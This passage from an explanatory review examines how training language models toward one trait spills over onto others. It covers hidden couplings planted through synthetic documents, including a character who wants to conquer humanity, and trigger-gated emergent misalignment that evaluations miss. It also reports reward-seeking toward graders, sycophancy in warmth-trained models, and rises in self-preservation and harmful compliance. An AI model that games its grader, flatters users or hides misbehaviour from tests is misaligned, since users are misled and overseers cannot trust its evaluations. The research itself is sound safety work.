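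| Documents, then questions and answers for a similar behaviour | 0–10% |

In the second row, the most important control, a model that learned to prefer owls without the documents did not start to prefer acacias, so the connection must have come from the documents. The first row shows that the documents alone had no visible effect, so a developer who tested the model after the first stage would have found nothing wrong. The effect also appeared in a second model, gpt-oss-20B, though in some cases less strongly. The lowest rate across both models was 23%.

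The last row shows that not all further training released the hidden behaviour. Models that had read about Quanquer and were then trained to be interested in chemistry or artificial intelligence talked about conquering humanity in at most 10% of responses.

Prompting can also bring out the second behaviour. When Hahm and colleagues skipped the second stage and instead instructed the model to show the first behaviour, the other one appeared in 45% to 56% of responses. The same instructions had no such effect on a model that had not been trained on the documents. A developer could therefore look for some couplings before fine-tuning by requesting a quality in the prompt and scoring the responses on everything else.

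Couplings can also form a chain. For each character, the researchers added 1,000 documents about a second character, who shared the first one's unwanted behaviour and had a new one. Ducky's second character discouraged friendships and recommended whisky. Training Qwen on the rubber-duck style led it to recommend whisky in 64% of responses, even though no document described both. The figures for the other two characters were 71% and 100%. Searching the training data for documents that mention both behaviours would not have found the cause.

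The characters were artificial, and 1,000 documents repeating the same odd pair of traits teach that pair much more strongly than training data usually would. The experiment shows that text can create couplings, but not how many of the couplings in ordinary models arose that way. Pretraining data does contain a lot of writing in which warmth goes with reassurance, or formality with difficult vocabulary.

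### The persona selection model

Hahm and colleagues designed their experiment around a broader hypothesis, the persona selection model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah published on Anthropic's alignment blog in 2026. According to the summary in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026), a language model learns a distribution of personas from its pretraining text, and later training changes how likely it is to act as each one when it plays the assistant. Fine-tuning on one quality therefore favours personas that have it, and the model picks up their other qualities too.

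The idea can be put as Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{persona} \mid \text{training examples}) \propto P(\text{training examples} \mid \text{persona})\,P(\text{persona})$$

Suppose a model answers the rice question as one of three personas: a kind nurse, a flatterer or a dry expert. Training then adds one example of a warm answer, which the nurse and the flatterer would each write with probability 0.9 and the expert with probability 0.1.

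| Persona | Before training | After a warm answer | After a warm answer that corrects the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind nurse | 30% | 64% | 79% |
| Flatterer | 10% | 21% | 3% |
| Dry expert | 60% | 14% | 18% |

The flatterer becomes twice as likely, although the example contains no flattery. In the last column, the warm answer also tells the user that they are wrong, which the flatterer would do with a probability of only 0.1, so the flatterer's probability falls to nearly zero. The numbers are invented, but they lead to a prediction that developers can test. Training examples that are warm in situations where a flatterer would behave differently should cause less flattery than examples that are merely warm.

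The persona model's weakness is that it can explain almost any result after the fact, because someone can imagine a persona with any two behaviours that turn out to go together. It makes firm predictions only if researchers decide beforehand which personas exist and what they are like. Hahm and colleagues could do this because they had written the documents.

### Emergent misalignment

The most extreme known spillover is emergent misalignment, which Betley, Warncke and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned models on narrow examples of bad behaviour, such as code with security flaws. According to Hunter and colleagues, the models then behaved badly across many subjects unrelated to code.

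The covariance law explains little here, because the training prompts were about programming and the harmful behaviour appeared in other conversations. A persona explanation fits better. People who put security flaws into code without mentioning them are more likely than most to be malicious, so training on such code would make malicious personas more likely, and those personas also give malicious advice about other things.

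When Betley and colleagues included a trigger in the prompts that led to insecure code, the models became misaligned only in conversations that contained the trigger. An evaluation without the trigger would have missed the misalignment. The hidden couplings in the October 2026 experiment were similar, except that exposing them took a round of fine-tuning instead of a phrase in the prompt.

### How traits spread under reinforcement learning

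Personas and couplings explain which behaviours are linked before training starts, but not why reinforcement learning might make a trait more common when no reward explicitly targets it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 3 December 2026) introduces a formal framework for studying this, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested the framework on several kinds of reinforcement learning.

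The covariance law contains the simplest pressure of this kind. Suppose that a response either has a trait or lacks it, and that a fraction $p$ of responses have it. In one small step, $p$ changes by

$$\Delta p \approx \eta\, p(1-p)\,\big(\bar s_{\text{with}} - \bar s_{\text{without}}\big)$$

where the two averages are the scores of responses with and without the trait. The trait doesn't have to cause the higher score. If a model happens to get more answers right when it writes in an overconfident tone, then rewarding correct answers will spread overconfidence.

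The model's starting point also matters because, in the formula, a trait's growth depends on how common it already is. If the average score is 0.1 higher for responses with a trait than for those without it, a step of size 1 raises the trait's share of responses from 2% to about 2.2%, or from 30% to about 32.1%. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls such effects "rich-get-richer" dynamics and uses a toy model to study how a model's traits before reinforcement learning influence the result.

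Van der Weij and colleagues use their framework to predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. They are particularly interested in one such strategy, reward-seeking, in which a model tries to work out what the grader will reward instead of doing the task for its own sake. To illustrate the prediction, suppose a skill specific to one environment gains 1 point of log-odds from each training batch in that environment, while a general strategy gains 0.1 from every batch in any environment. After 100 batches in one environment, the specific skill has gained 100 points and the general strategy 10. If the same 100 batches are spread over 100 environments, each specific skill gains 1 point and the general strategy still gains 10.

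*Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical toy model. In the model, reward-seeking comes to dominate if training is varied enough, however rare it is at the start. This depends on how well reward-seeking transfers between environments, and one reader commented that it must transfer better than the local skills can be learned. Another objected that generality alone doesn't identify reward-seeking, since arithmetic is also useful in many environments and is harmless. More varied training could therefore spread good general habits as well as bad ones.

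So far, the idea that varied training encourages reward-seeking rests more on theory than on evidence, and the evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and used synthetic documents to teach each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions were more inclined to do what the grader wanted. In December, vigji tried the same experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). However, one person did this replication during a course, and Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce the effect.

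### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations can all be true at once, but some results fit one much better than others. The Acaciawl experiment separates couplings from the covariance law. The questions about animals and the answers about owls gave the model no chance to express a view about trees, so the two preferences could not vary together in the training responses. The preference for acacias still appeared, and it depended on documents from an earlier stage. In the mathematics experiment, accuracy fell on problems of the same kind as those in training, and most of the drop disappeared when the model was trained on accuracy alone, so competition between the rewards is enough to explain much of it.

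The whisky result does not fit well with a strict version of persona selection. If training on the rubber-duck style only made the model more likely to act as Ducky, the model should have started to discourage friendships but not to recommend whisky, which was another character's behaviour. The model may have merged the two characters into one persona, or it may have learned separate links between behaviours, so that one led to the next. Betley (2026) argues in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* for describing models in smaller units than whole personas. These "cognitive patterns" are computations that influence what a model does in particular contexts and gain or lose influence during training. That description fits the whisky result better, but it is a proposed vocabulary and does not yet predict which patterns will strengthen together.

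Spillover also depends on the training method. In their study of 24 traits, Hunter and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning and GRPO caused different spillover even when both targeted the same trait. A persona associated with warmth should appear however warmth is trained, so persona selection cannot fully explain spillover. They also found drift, meaning changes that occurred whichever trait they targeted, which can be explained without personas or couplings.

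Other evidence fits more than one explanation. Adding an instruction to the training prompts that explicitly asks for the bad behaviour reduces emergent misalignment. On the persona account, this is because writing insecure code on request reveals little about the writer's character. But the researchers who developed the technique suggest that the instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising to the model, so training changes the model less. Comparing models trained with and without the instruction, whose parameters had moved equally far, could separate the two explanations. If the difference in misalignment disappeared, the smaller update would be the better explanation.

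## How can spillover be measured?

None of these explanations predicts spillover well enough to replace testing. A developer who has made a chatbot warmer still has to compare it with the earlier version on the qualities that were supposed to stay the same. This comparison can easily mislead, because almost any fine-tuning shifts many scores a little, and scores also vary by chance.

### A before-and-after test

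A sound test has six steps:

1. Before training, list the off-target dimensions and decide how large a change in each would matter.
2. For each dimension, collect prompts whose answers can show more or less of it, and keep them out of the training data.
3. Sample several responses to each prompt from the starting model and score them.
4. Train one copy of the model on the target and another on similar data without the target.
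5. Score both copies with the same prompts, sampling settings and judge.
6. Repeat the training with different random seeds.

Listing the dimensions first prevents a developer from measuring fifty qualities and then reporting only the ones that held steady. If the developer trains for several targets, the results form a matrix, with a row for each target and a column for each measured dimension. These invented figures are changes in points out of 100:

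| Trained on | Warmth | Accuracy | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm answers | +30 | −6 | −8 |
| Brief answers | −5 | −4 | +35 |
| Neutral answers | +1 | −3 | −1 |

Training on warm answers lowered accuracy by 6 points, and training on neutral answers lowered it by 3. So probably only 3 of the 6 points come from warmth, and the rest come from drift caused by the training itself.

The prompts must give each quality a chance to appear. The question about leftover rice can reveal a loss of accuracy, but a request for a poem about rain can't. The test should also include near-scope prompts like those in C3PO.

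Results should also be split by type of prompt. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) used DPO to reduce gender bias in three models from 2023 and 2024, then tested them on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories that covers nine attributes, including gender, age and physical appearance. Half of the stories contain enough information to answer the question, and for the other half the right answer is that nobody can tell.

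Accuracy rose for every attribute in every model when all the questions were pooled. But accuracy for physical appearance fell in all three models on the unanswerable questions (p < 0.001). This drop isn't visible in the pooled figures because accuracy on the answerable questions rose by more. Some of the improvement also had little to do with bias. Mistral 7B often failed to reply with a single letter before training, and its share of valid replies to questions about physical appearance rose by 7 percentage points afterwards. A control model trained on neutral multiple-choice questions would have shown how much of the gain came from learning the format.

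### Controls, repeat runs and false alarms

The control's training data should match the target data in everything except the target, including the number of examples, the kind of prompt and the writer. The writer matters because a fine-tuned model picks up habits from the model or person that wrote its examples. In an early experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on answers that three other models gave without being asked for any particular trait. Llama's traits tended to shift towards the writer's. The correlation between Llama's shifts and the writer's original differences from Llama was 0.90 for Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for GPT-4.1 mini, but only 0.38 for Nemotron, no better than chance. A control trained in the opposite direction, like the cold-style models in the warmth study in the next section, can also show whether a change comes from the target or from any strong change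 of style.

Repeat runs matter because training the same model twice on the same data can give different results. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a Greek reasoning test. That 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had measured. By then, they had built five new datasets to fix a problem that may have been noise.

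Their formula for the number of runs needed in each condition is

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference to detect and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs, here 4.4 points. Detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% probability would take about 11 runs per condition. Three runs give only a rough estimate of $\sigma$, but that is enough to show that one run per condition can't settle differences of a few points. The noise also varied by dimension, since the model reasoned in Greek in all three runs, including the one with the poor score. A developer therefore needs a separate estimate of the noise for each dimension.

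Repeating every condition can cost too much. As a compromise, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) repeated just one setting five times, with different samples of training documents. The researchers picked the setting whose results had varied most in earlier work, so its spread should be closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

Measuring many dimensions also produces false alarms. If nothing has changed and a developer tests 20 dimensions at the 5% level, an average of one will appear to have changed. For independent tests, the Benjamini-Hochberg correction keeps the expected share of false alarms among the reported changes to at most 5%. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05 \times k/m$, and counts the first $k$ results as significant. With p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.035,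 0.20 and 0.60, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so only the first two results are significant. Without the correction, the third would also count.

### Showing that a quality has stayed the same

With few enough prompts, a test will miss even a large loss of accuracy, so finding no significant change doesn't show that nothing changed. A developer usually wants to show that any change is too small to matter, which requires a different test.

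An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the change is at least as large as some margin $m$, chosen in advance:

$$H_0: |\mu_{\text{after}} - \mu_{\text{before}}| \ge m$$

The developer can conclude that the quality has changed by less than $m$ only if the data reject this assumption. The usual method is two one-sided tests, one against a fall of at least $m$ and one against a rise of at least $m$. At the 5% level, both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between $-m$ and $+m$. The primer *Multiple testing* (2026) explains that the pair needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because the true change can't be both a large fall and a large rise.

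Suppose a developer will accept a change in accuracy of up to 2 percentage points. After training for warmth, 12% of answers have gone from right to wrong or from wrong to right, with slightly more getting worse, so accuracy has fallen by 0.6 points. What the developer can conclude depends on the number of questions:

| Questions | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | 90% interval for the change | Significant change? | Within 2 points? |
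|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63 | 57 | −2.4 to +1.2 | No | Not shown |
| 4,000 | 252 | 228 | −1.5 to +0.3 | No | Yes |
| 20,000 | 1,260 | 1,140 | −1.0 to −0.2 | Yes | Yes |

With 1,000 questions, the developer can't conclude that there is a loss, but can't rule out an unacceptable one either. With 20,000, they can detect a loss, but it is too small to matter by their own standard.

Equivalence can be tested in the same way for ratings. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares a small trained model with GPT-4o mini on a 5-point scale, with an equivalence margin of 0.25 points. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229, which is within the margin, so the two models pass the equivalence test. They probably still differ slightly, since the interval excludes zero. A common rule of thumb, half a standard deviation, would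 have given a margin of 0.44 and made the test much easier to pass.

How many questions a test needs depends on how often the two models disagree. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, worked this out for models that developers had compressed to save memory. If $p_d$ is the share of questions on which exactly one model is right, and the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of showing equivalence takes about

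$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645+1.28)\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2$$

For a margin of 2 points and $p_d = 0.12$, the median across Singh's 1,707 comparisons, this gives about 2,570 questions. Halving the margin quadruples the number. Singh's table gives 1,855 because it uses 0.84 in place of 1.28. With 1,855 questions, the chance of passing each one-sided test is 80%, but the chance of passing both is only 60%.

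Singh also found that an unchanged average can hide many changed answers. In 145 comparisons, the compressed model was exactly as accurate as the original, yet in 128 of these the two models got different questions right. Although this result comes from compression, gains and losses could also cancel out in fine-tuning, for example if a chatbot became more accurate about cooking and less accurate about medicine. Developers should therefore report how many answers went from wrong to right and how many went from right to wrong, along with the net change.

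Researchers disagree about whether they must choose the margin before seeing the results. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin that the data support, which avoids an arbitrary choice and lets readers apply their own standard. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) also calculates margins afterwards but treats them only as limits on the size of the effect, not as proof of equivalence. In one of its comparisons, the data could exclude only effects above 0.43 standard deviations, which it calls inconclusive. A developer deciding whether to release a model has more reason to fix the margin first, because someone who has already seen a 4-point loss may be tempted to call it acceptable. None of the 16 published equivalence claims that Singh audited had stated a margin in advance.

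All these intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. A very large test can show that one trained model is as accurate as its starting point, but the same training with another seed might produce a less accurate one.

### A matrix of 24 traits

Hunter and colleagues carried out the broadest test of spillover from training so far, published in October 2026. They chose 24 traits, including agreeableness, sycophancy, certainty, risk affinity and power-seeking, and tried to increase each one in four ways:

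- a system prompt asking for the trait
- eight example answers placed in the prompt
- supervised fine-tuning on 50 example answers
- GRPO, with an LLM judge's score for the trait as the reward

The three models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version from before it was trained as an assistant, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Not every method suited every model, so there were 240 combinations of trait, method and model. For each combination, the researchers scored the resulting model on all 24 traits, using at least 100 test questions per trait.

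Overlapping questions could create spillover that isn't there. If a question meant to test power-seeking also invites narcissism, a more narcissistic model will appear to seek power. Hunter and colleagues had a high-trait and a low-trait reference answer for every question, and used them to filter the questions in five stages:

1. They checked that the judge gave no score when an answer was clearly irrelevant to a trait.
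2. They scored every reference answer on every other trait.
3. They removed questions whose two answers also differed too much on more than one unintended trait.
4. A language model rewrote the removed questions, and the researchers kept the versions with the least overlap.
5. They generated new questions to replace any that were still missing.

When the researchers tested the models, the judge first decided whether each response gave any evidence about the trait, and the researchers discarded those that didn't. This avoids giving a narcissism score to a recipe, for example. But if training changes which questions produce evidence, the averages before and after training cover somewhat different questions.

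GPT-5.6-luna scored the remaining responses from 0 to 100. The spillover from trait $A$ onto trait $B$ is

$$S(A \to B) = \frac{1}{\sigma_B}\left[\overline{\text{logit}\Big(\frac{s_{\text{after}}+0.5}{101}\Big)} - \overline{\text{logit}\Big(\frac{s_{\text{before}}+0.5}{101}\Big)}\right], \qquad \text{logit}(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

where $s$ is a score for trait $B$, the bars are averages over test questions, and $\sigma_B$ is the standard deviation of the transformed scores. The transformation stretches the ends of the scale. A rise from 90 to 98 counts as 1.52 before dividing by $\sigma_B$, whereas a rise from 50 to 58 counts as only 0.32. A model that already scores 90 has little room to improve, so without this step its changes would look small.

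### How much spillover there was, and what predicted it

The researchers excluded the 24 runs that moved the intended trait by less than 0.2 standard deviations. Supervised fine-tuning failed to increase agreeableness or caring about the user in either of the models that had been trained as assistants, perhaps because those models already scored highly. These traits are the closest to warmth, so the results give little information about what happens when supervised fine-tuning makes an ordinary chatbot warmer.

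The researchers also trained some models to show less of a trait, which brought the total to 237 successful runs. For each run, they divided the average size of the off-target changes by the size of the intended change. The median ratio was 0.27, and runs that changed the target more also tended to change other traits more. The ratio probably overstates real spillover a little because it ignores the sign of each change, so random noise never cancels out. An average can also hide large individual effects. Fine-tuning a model to claim that it is sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations. Training for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and lowered agreeableness by 0.52.

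The researchers then compared ways of predicting the spillover from supervised fine-tuning. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured spillover, where 1 means the prediction ranked every effect correctly and 0 means it ranked them no better than chance.

| Prediction based on | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning in the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
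| The average effect of training the model on other traits (drift) | 0.58 |
| GRPO for the same trait in the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with its best instructions | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning the model on neutral answers | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, from $B$ onto $A$ | 0.18 |

Claude Opus 5.5 could read the trait definitions, test questions and judging instructions, but not the results. The researchers gave it ten sets of instructions, some based on theories of how fine-tuning generalises. None did clearly better than asking for its intuition. They also had it apply what psychologists know about human personality, which gives the figure of 0.32. Using this approach, it predicted that cooperation training would make a model more agreeable, but the training made the model less agreeable.

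A system prompt predicted spillover much better than Claude did and takes almost no effort to test, so the prompting check for hidden couplings can also help forecast ordinary spillover. Applying the same training to another model gave the best forecasts, but the correlation of 0.71 includes any drift the models share as well as the effects of the chosen trait.

### Drift

For the drift prediction, Hunter and colleagues ignored the target. They predicted the change in sycophancy, for example, by averaging its change across all the runs with other targets. This predicted the changes as well as using the system prompt did, so much of the measured spillover had little to do with the trait being trained.

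On average, fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B made it show less care for the user, claim sentience more often and refuse fewer harmful requests. These changes made it more like its base version. Across the 24 traits, drift had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the base and assistant versions, or 0.72 after correcting for a general pull towards the middle of the scale. This is probably because fine-tuning on almost anything partly undoes the training that turned the base model into an assistant.

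The neutral control suggests a smaller role for drift. The researchers fine-tuned each model on three datasets that targeted nothing in particular:

| Change in Qwen3.5-9B, in standard deviations | Average over other targets | Neutral data |
|---|---|---|
| Caring about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |
| Claiming sentience | +0.72 | +0.15 |
| Complying with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |

The neutral data moved these traits in the same direction, but only a fifth to a third as much. This may be because the average depends on which traits were targeted. Several of the 24 traits are unpleasant, such as narcissism and spitefulness, and training for any of them could make a model care less about the user. That change would show up in the average as drift, even though it comes from the targets. The neutral runs are therefore a better baseline to subtract.

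### Weaknesses of the 24-trait study

Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once. Patterns across hundreds of trait pairs can hold despite noise in individual runs, but a single entry in the matrix, such as the effect of certainty on agreeableness, could change considerably with a different random seed.

The scores also come from a single LLM judge. A second judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, ranked 1,200 responses similarly, with a correlation of 0.92, but people checked only a few. Two judges can share a halo effect, and the researchers could have used CorrGap to test for one if they had collected human scores on several traits. In the GRPO runs, the same judge supplied both the reward and the final scores, so the models may have learned to score well with that judge in particular.

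Finally, the example answers never show one trait alone. An answer that displays certainty may also be blunt, and a model trained on it learns both. So some of the spillover in the matrix is ordinary learning from the examples. Some traits, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, also overlap by definition. The matrix is therefore weak evidence about what causes spillover, though this hardly matters to a developer, because the trained model is blunter either way.

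### Activation steering

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights, so researchers can test many more behaviours than they could afford to train. In the simplest version, they record the model's activations on prompts that bring out a behaviour and on prompts that suppress it. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $v$, which they add to the activations at one layer while the model writes:

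$$h' = h + \alpha\, \bar n\, v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength, and $\bar n$ adjusts for the usual size of activations at that layer. Setting $\alpha$ to zero restores the original model.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, built a matrix of 67 behaviours for Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used 96 prompts from six contexts, such as coding, emotional support and ambiguous requests like "Book me a flight". For each behaviour, they steered the model at five strengths and sampled four responses to each prompt at every strength. An LLM judge scored each response on all 67 behaviours, usually from 1 to 4. Each entry in the matrix is the slope of a behaviour's score against steering strength, averaged over prompts. Each model required about 128,000 responses.

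After the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, about twice the smallest effect the test could detect. In a smaller control experiment, steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so simply disturbing the model does not explain the side effects.

About 64% of the variation came from one pattern, in which many directions made responses either more elaborate, with more examples and explanation, or terser. The effect of steering one trait on another often differed from the reverse effect. Steering Gemma-3-4B to be thorough made it disclose uncertainty more, while steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

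A common shortcut for predicting side effects is to measure the angle between two steering directions. The angle between thoroughness and uncertainty is the same whichever one is steered, so this method can't predict opposite effects in the two cases. In Ong and colleagues' tests, the best version explained at most 23% of the variation in held-out behaviours.

Their alternative uses only normal responses. They train a linear map $W$ to predict activations at a later layer from those at the steered layer, and a probe $r_j$ to predict the judge's score for behaviour $j$ from the later activations. The forecast for steering behaviour $i$ is then

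$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

A positive number means that behaviour $j$ should increase. For the 10% of effects the method forecast to be largest, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. However, the simple angle method reached 66% to 75% on its own largest forecasts, and the difference between the two methods was not significant in any model. The new method is more clearly better at ranking which behaviours will change most, though its correlation with the measured effects was only about 0.27 to 0.39 in Ong and colleagues' main test.

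The judge is also a weakness here. One of the researchers rated examples of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and the ratings agreed with those scores closely enough to meet the team's standard for only four of the behaviours.

### Eleven side effects of steering

Ong and colleagues varied the behaviour and used one steering method. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models from 2024. The target was always to bring a particular concept into the response. The team measured eleven side effects:

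- fluency, relevance to the instruction, and obedience to explicit constraints
- language understanding, general knowledge and mathematics
- truthfulness, and two measures of social bias
- how often jailbreaks succeeded, and how often the model refused harmless requests

The composite is the average decline across all eleven measures, with each decline divided by the length of that measure's scale. A composite of 0.12 therefore means an average decline of 12% of the scale. Like any weighted sum, the composite can hide a large decline in one measure.

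Stronger steering generally had larger side effects. On the larger Gemma model, one of the most effective methods raised the concept score by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, with a composite of 0.12. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without also having larger side effects. To check that this didn't depend on weighting the eleven measures equally, Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights. The prompt remained unbeaten in over 99.8% of them, and in about 90% when the weights were concentrated on a few measures.

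Side effects were often worse on prompts unlike those used to develop the steering. When the researchers switched the smaller model from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the concept usually appeared about as strongly as before. But relevance to the instruction fell more than it had in English for 11 of 13 methods, and fluency fell more for 9. Some loss of relevance was built into the task, because the training examples could mention the concept even where it didn't fit, but that was equally true in English.

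### What carries over from steering to training

Most of the design for measuring spillover from steering also works for training. A test of training can use prompts from several contexts, correct for multiple comparisons and measure spillover between each pair of qualities in both directions. Saving the model at several points during training would provide versions trained by different amounts, much like a range of steering strengths. Developers could then compare two training methods at the same gain in warmth. Otherwise, one method might seem to have fewer side effects only because it changed the model less.

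The warning about new kinds of prompts probably applies to fine-tuning too, since Yang and colleagues also tested it. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, relevance fell by 0.30 points in English and 0.47 in the other languages. With full fine-tuning, it fell by 0.68 in English and 0.69 in the other languages, but the team tested that method on only 13 concepts.

The results for particular pairs of behaviours are much less likely to transfer from steering to training. Steering adds one fixed direction at every token, while training changes many parameters in ways that depend on the examples. Hunter and colleagues found only a moderate correlation even between two kinds of training for the same trait. Neither steering team checked its matrix against one from trained models.

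Steering and fine-tuning also differ in drift. Random steering barely changed behaviour, whereas fine-tuning on neutral data visibly changed it. In an early experiment on a Qwen base model, Hunter and colleagues measured how fine-tuning for each of 24 traits had moved the activations. All the shifts pointed partly in the same direction, and that shared component made up about half of their length. A steering experiment leaves out this component, so it can't replace a control model trained on neutral data.

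## What happened when models were trained towards particular qualities?

In the most direct experiment on a single quality, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five chatbots to sound warmer, and all five then gave more wrong answers (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*).

### Five warmer models

The researchers define warmth as how much a model's outputs lead users to infer good intentions. They took their training data from a public collection of user-donated chats, selecting 1,617 conversations. These were drawn equally from six kinds, including factual questions, requests for advice and requests that the chatbot had refused. GPT-4o then rewrote all 3,667 of the chatbot's responses to be warmer, with instructions to preserve their exact meaning and factual accuracy.

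The team fine-tuned five models from 2024 on the rewritten responses: Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4o. To track warmth, they used GPT-2 to calculate how much more likely a text is after words such as "My friend said" than after words such as "The stranger said". Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested the models after two passes. People also rated the fine-tuned models' outputs as warmer than those of the original models.

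The tests used 125 questions about conspiracy theories and 500 from each of three other sets. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its marks against human judgements.

| Test | Subject | Extra errors in warm models |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical exam questions, reworded as questions about a relative | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
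| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 points |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the tests. In a regression that accounts for differences between models and tests, the average increase was 7.4 percentage points. Relative to each test's starting error rate, the average increase was 60%. The increases of 10 to 30 points in the abstract are larger than any of the four averages, so they presumably refer to the models and prompts with the worst results.

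### When the user is sad or mistaken

People often mention their feelings when they want advice, so Ibrahim and colleagues added to each question a sentence about the user's emotions, their relationship with the chatbot or how much the answer mattered. In half of the conditions, they also added a wrong belief. For example, a user might ask for the capital of France and say they think it is London.

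| Added to the question | Extra errors in warm models, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| Relationship with the chatbot | 6.6 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the chatbot | 5.2 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Messages expressing sadness had the largest effect of any single kind. Those expressing anger, happiness or closeness made no significant difference, so emotional language in general isn't the problem. The last row has a slightly different baseline of 6.8 points, which matches the simple average of the four tests.

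The researchers define sycophancy as affirming a user's belief whether or not it is correct. Greater sycophancy accounts for about 4 points of the 11-point gap on wrong beliefs. The rest comes from a general loss of accuracy, since the warm models made about 7 points more errors even when users expressed no opinion.

### Four checks on the cause

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with its target, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested four other explanations.

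A general loss of ability would also have lowered scores on standard benchmarks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. The researchers did not test statistically whether the results were equivalent. A developer who ran only these benchmarks would probably have approved four of the five models.

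Warm responses were also shorter than the originals, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and might have left out information that made the originals correct. Every 100 extra characters was associated with 0.32 points fewer errors, so the 143-character difference should account for about half a point. Adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth on errors from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

The most important check was training in the opposite direction. The researchers rewrote the same conversations in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral style and used them to fine-tune Qwen, the larger Llama and GPT-4o. The error rates of these "cold" models ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below, depending on the model and the kind of question. They were lower than the warm models' in every condition, significantly so in 79%. The team's preprint, *Training language models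 to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), had reported significant differences in about 90% of conditions, but it included only Qwen and Llama.

Cold training is a good control for drift because it uses the same prompts as warm training, and the same model rewrote the answers. But the cold style could itself change the error rate. Suppose that fine-tuning on any rewritten answers raises the error rate by 3 points, while a direct style lowers it by 3. The cold model would then look unchanged, and only part of the warm model's drop in accuracy would come from warmth. Training on answers that GPT-4o had paraphrased without changing their tone would separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of style. The comparison is also weaker for GPT-4o because the team had to use a lower learning rate for the cold version to keep training stable.

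The researchers also put the warmth instructions in the system prompts of the same three original models, without any training. Accuracy fell again, by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama when users stated wrong beliefs, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning. This makes it less likely that the accuracy loss after fine-tuning was an accident of the training procedure. It also fits Hunter and colleagues' finding that system prompting predicts the spillover from fine-tuning moderately well.

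### What the warmth study cannot show

The warmer training examples used expressions of empathy, informal language, words like "we" and validation of the user. Validation is close to agreement, so a model that learns to tell users that their feelings make sense may also tell them that their beliefs do. The study can't show whether accuracy would have fallen as much if the definition of warmth had left out validation.

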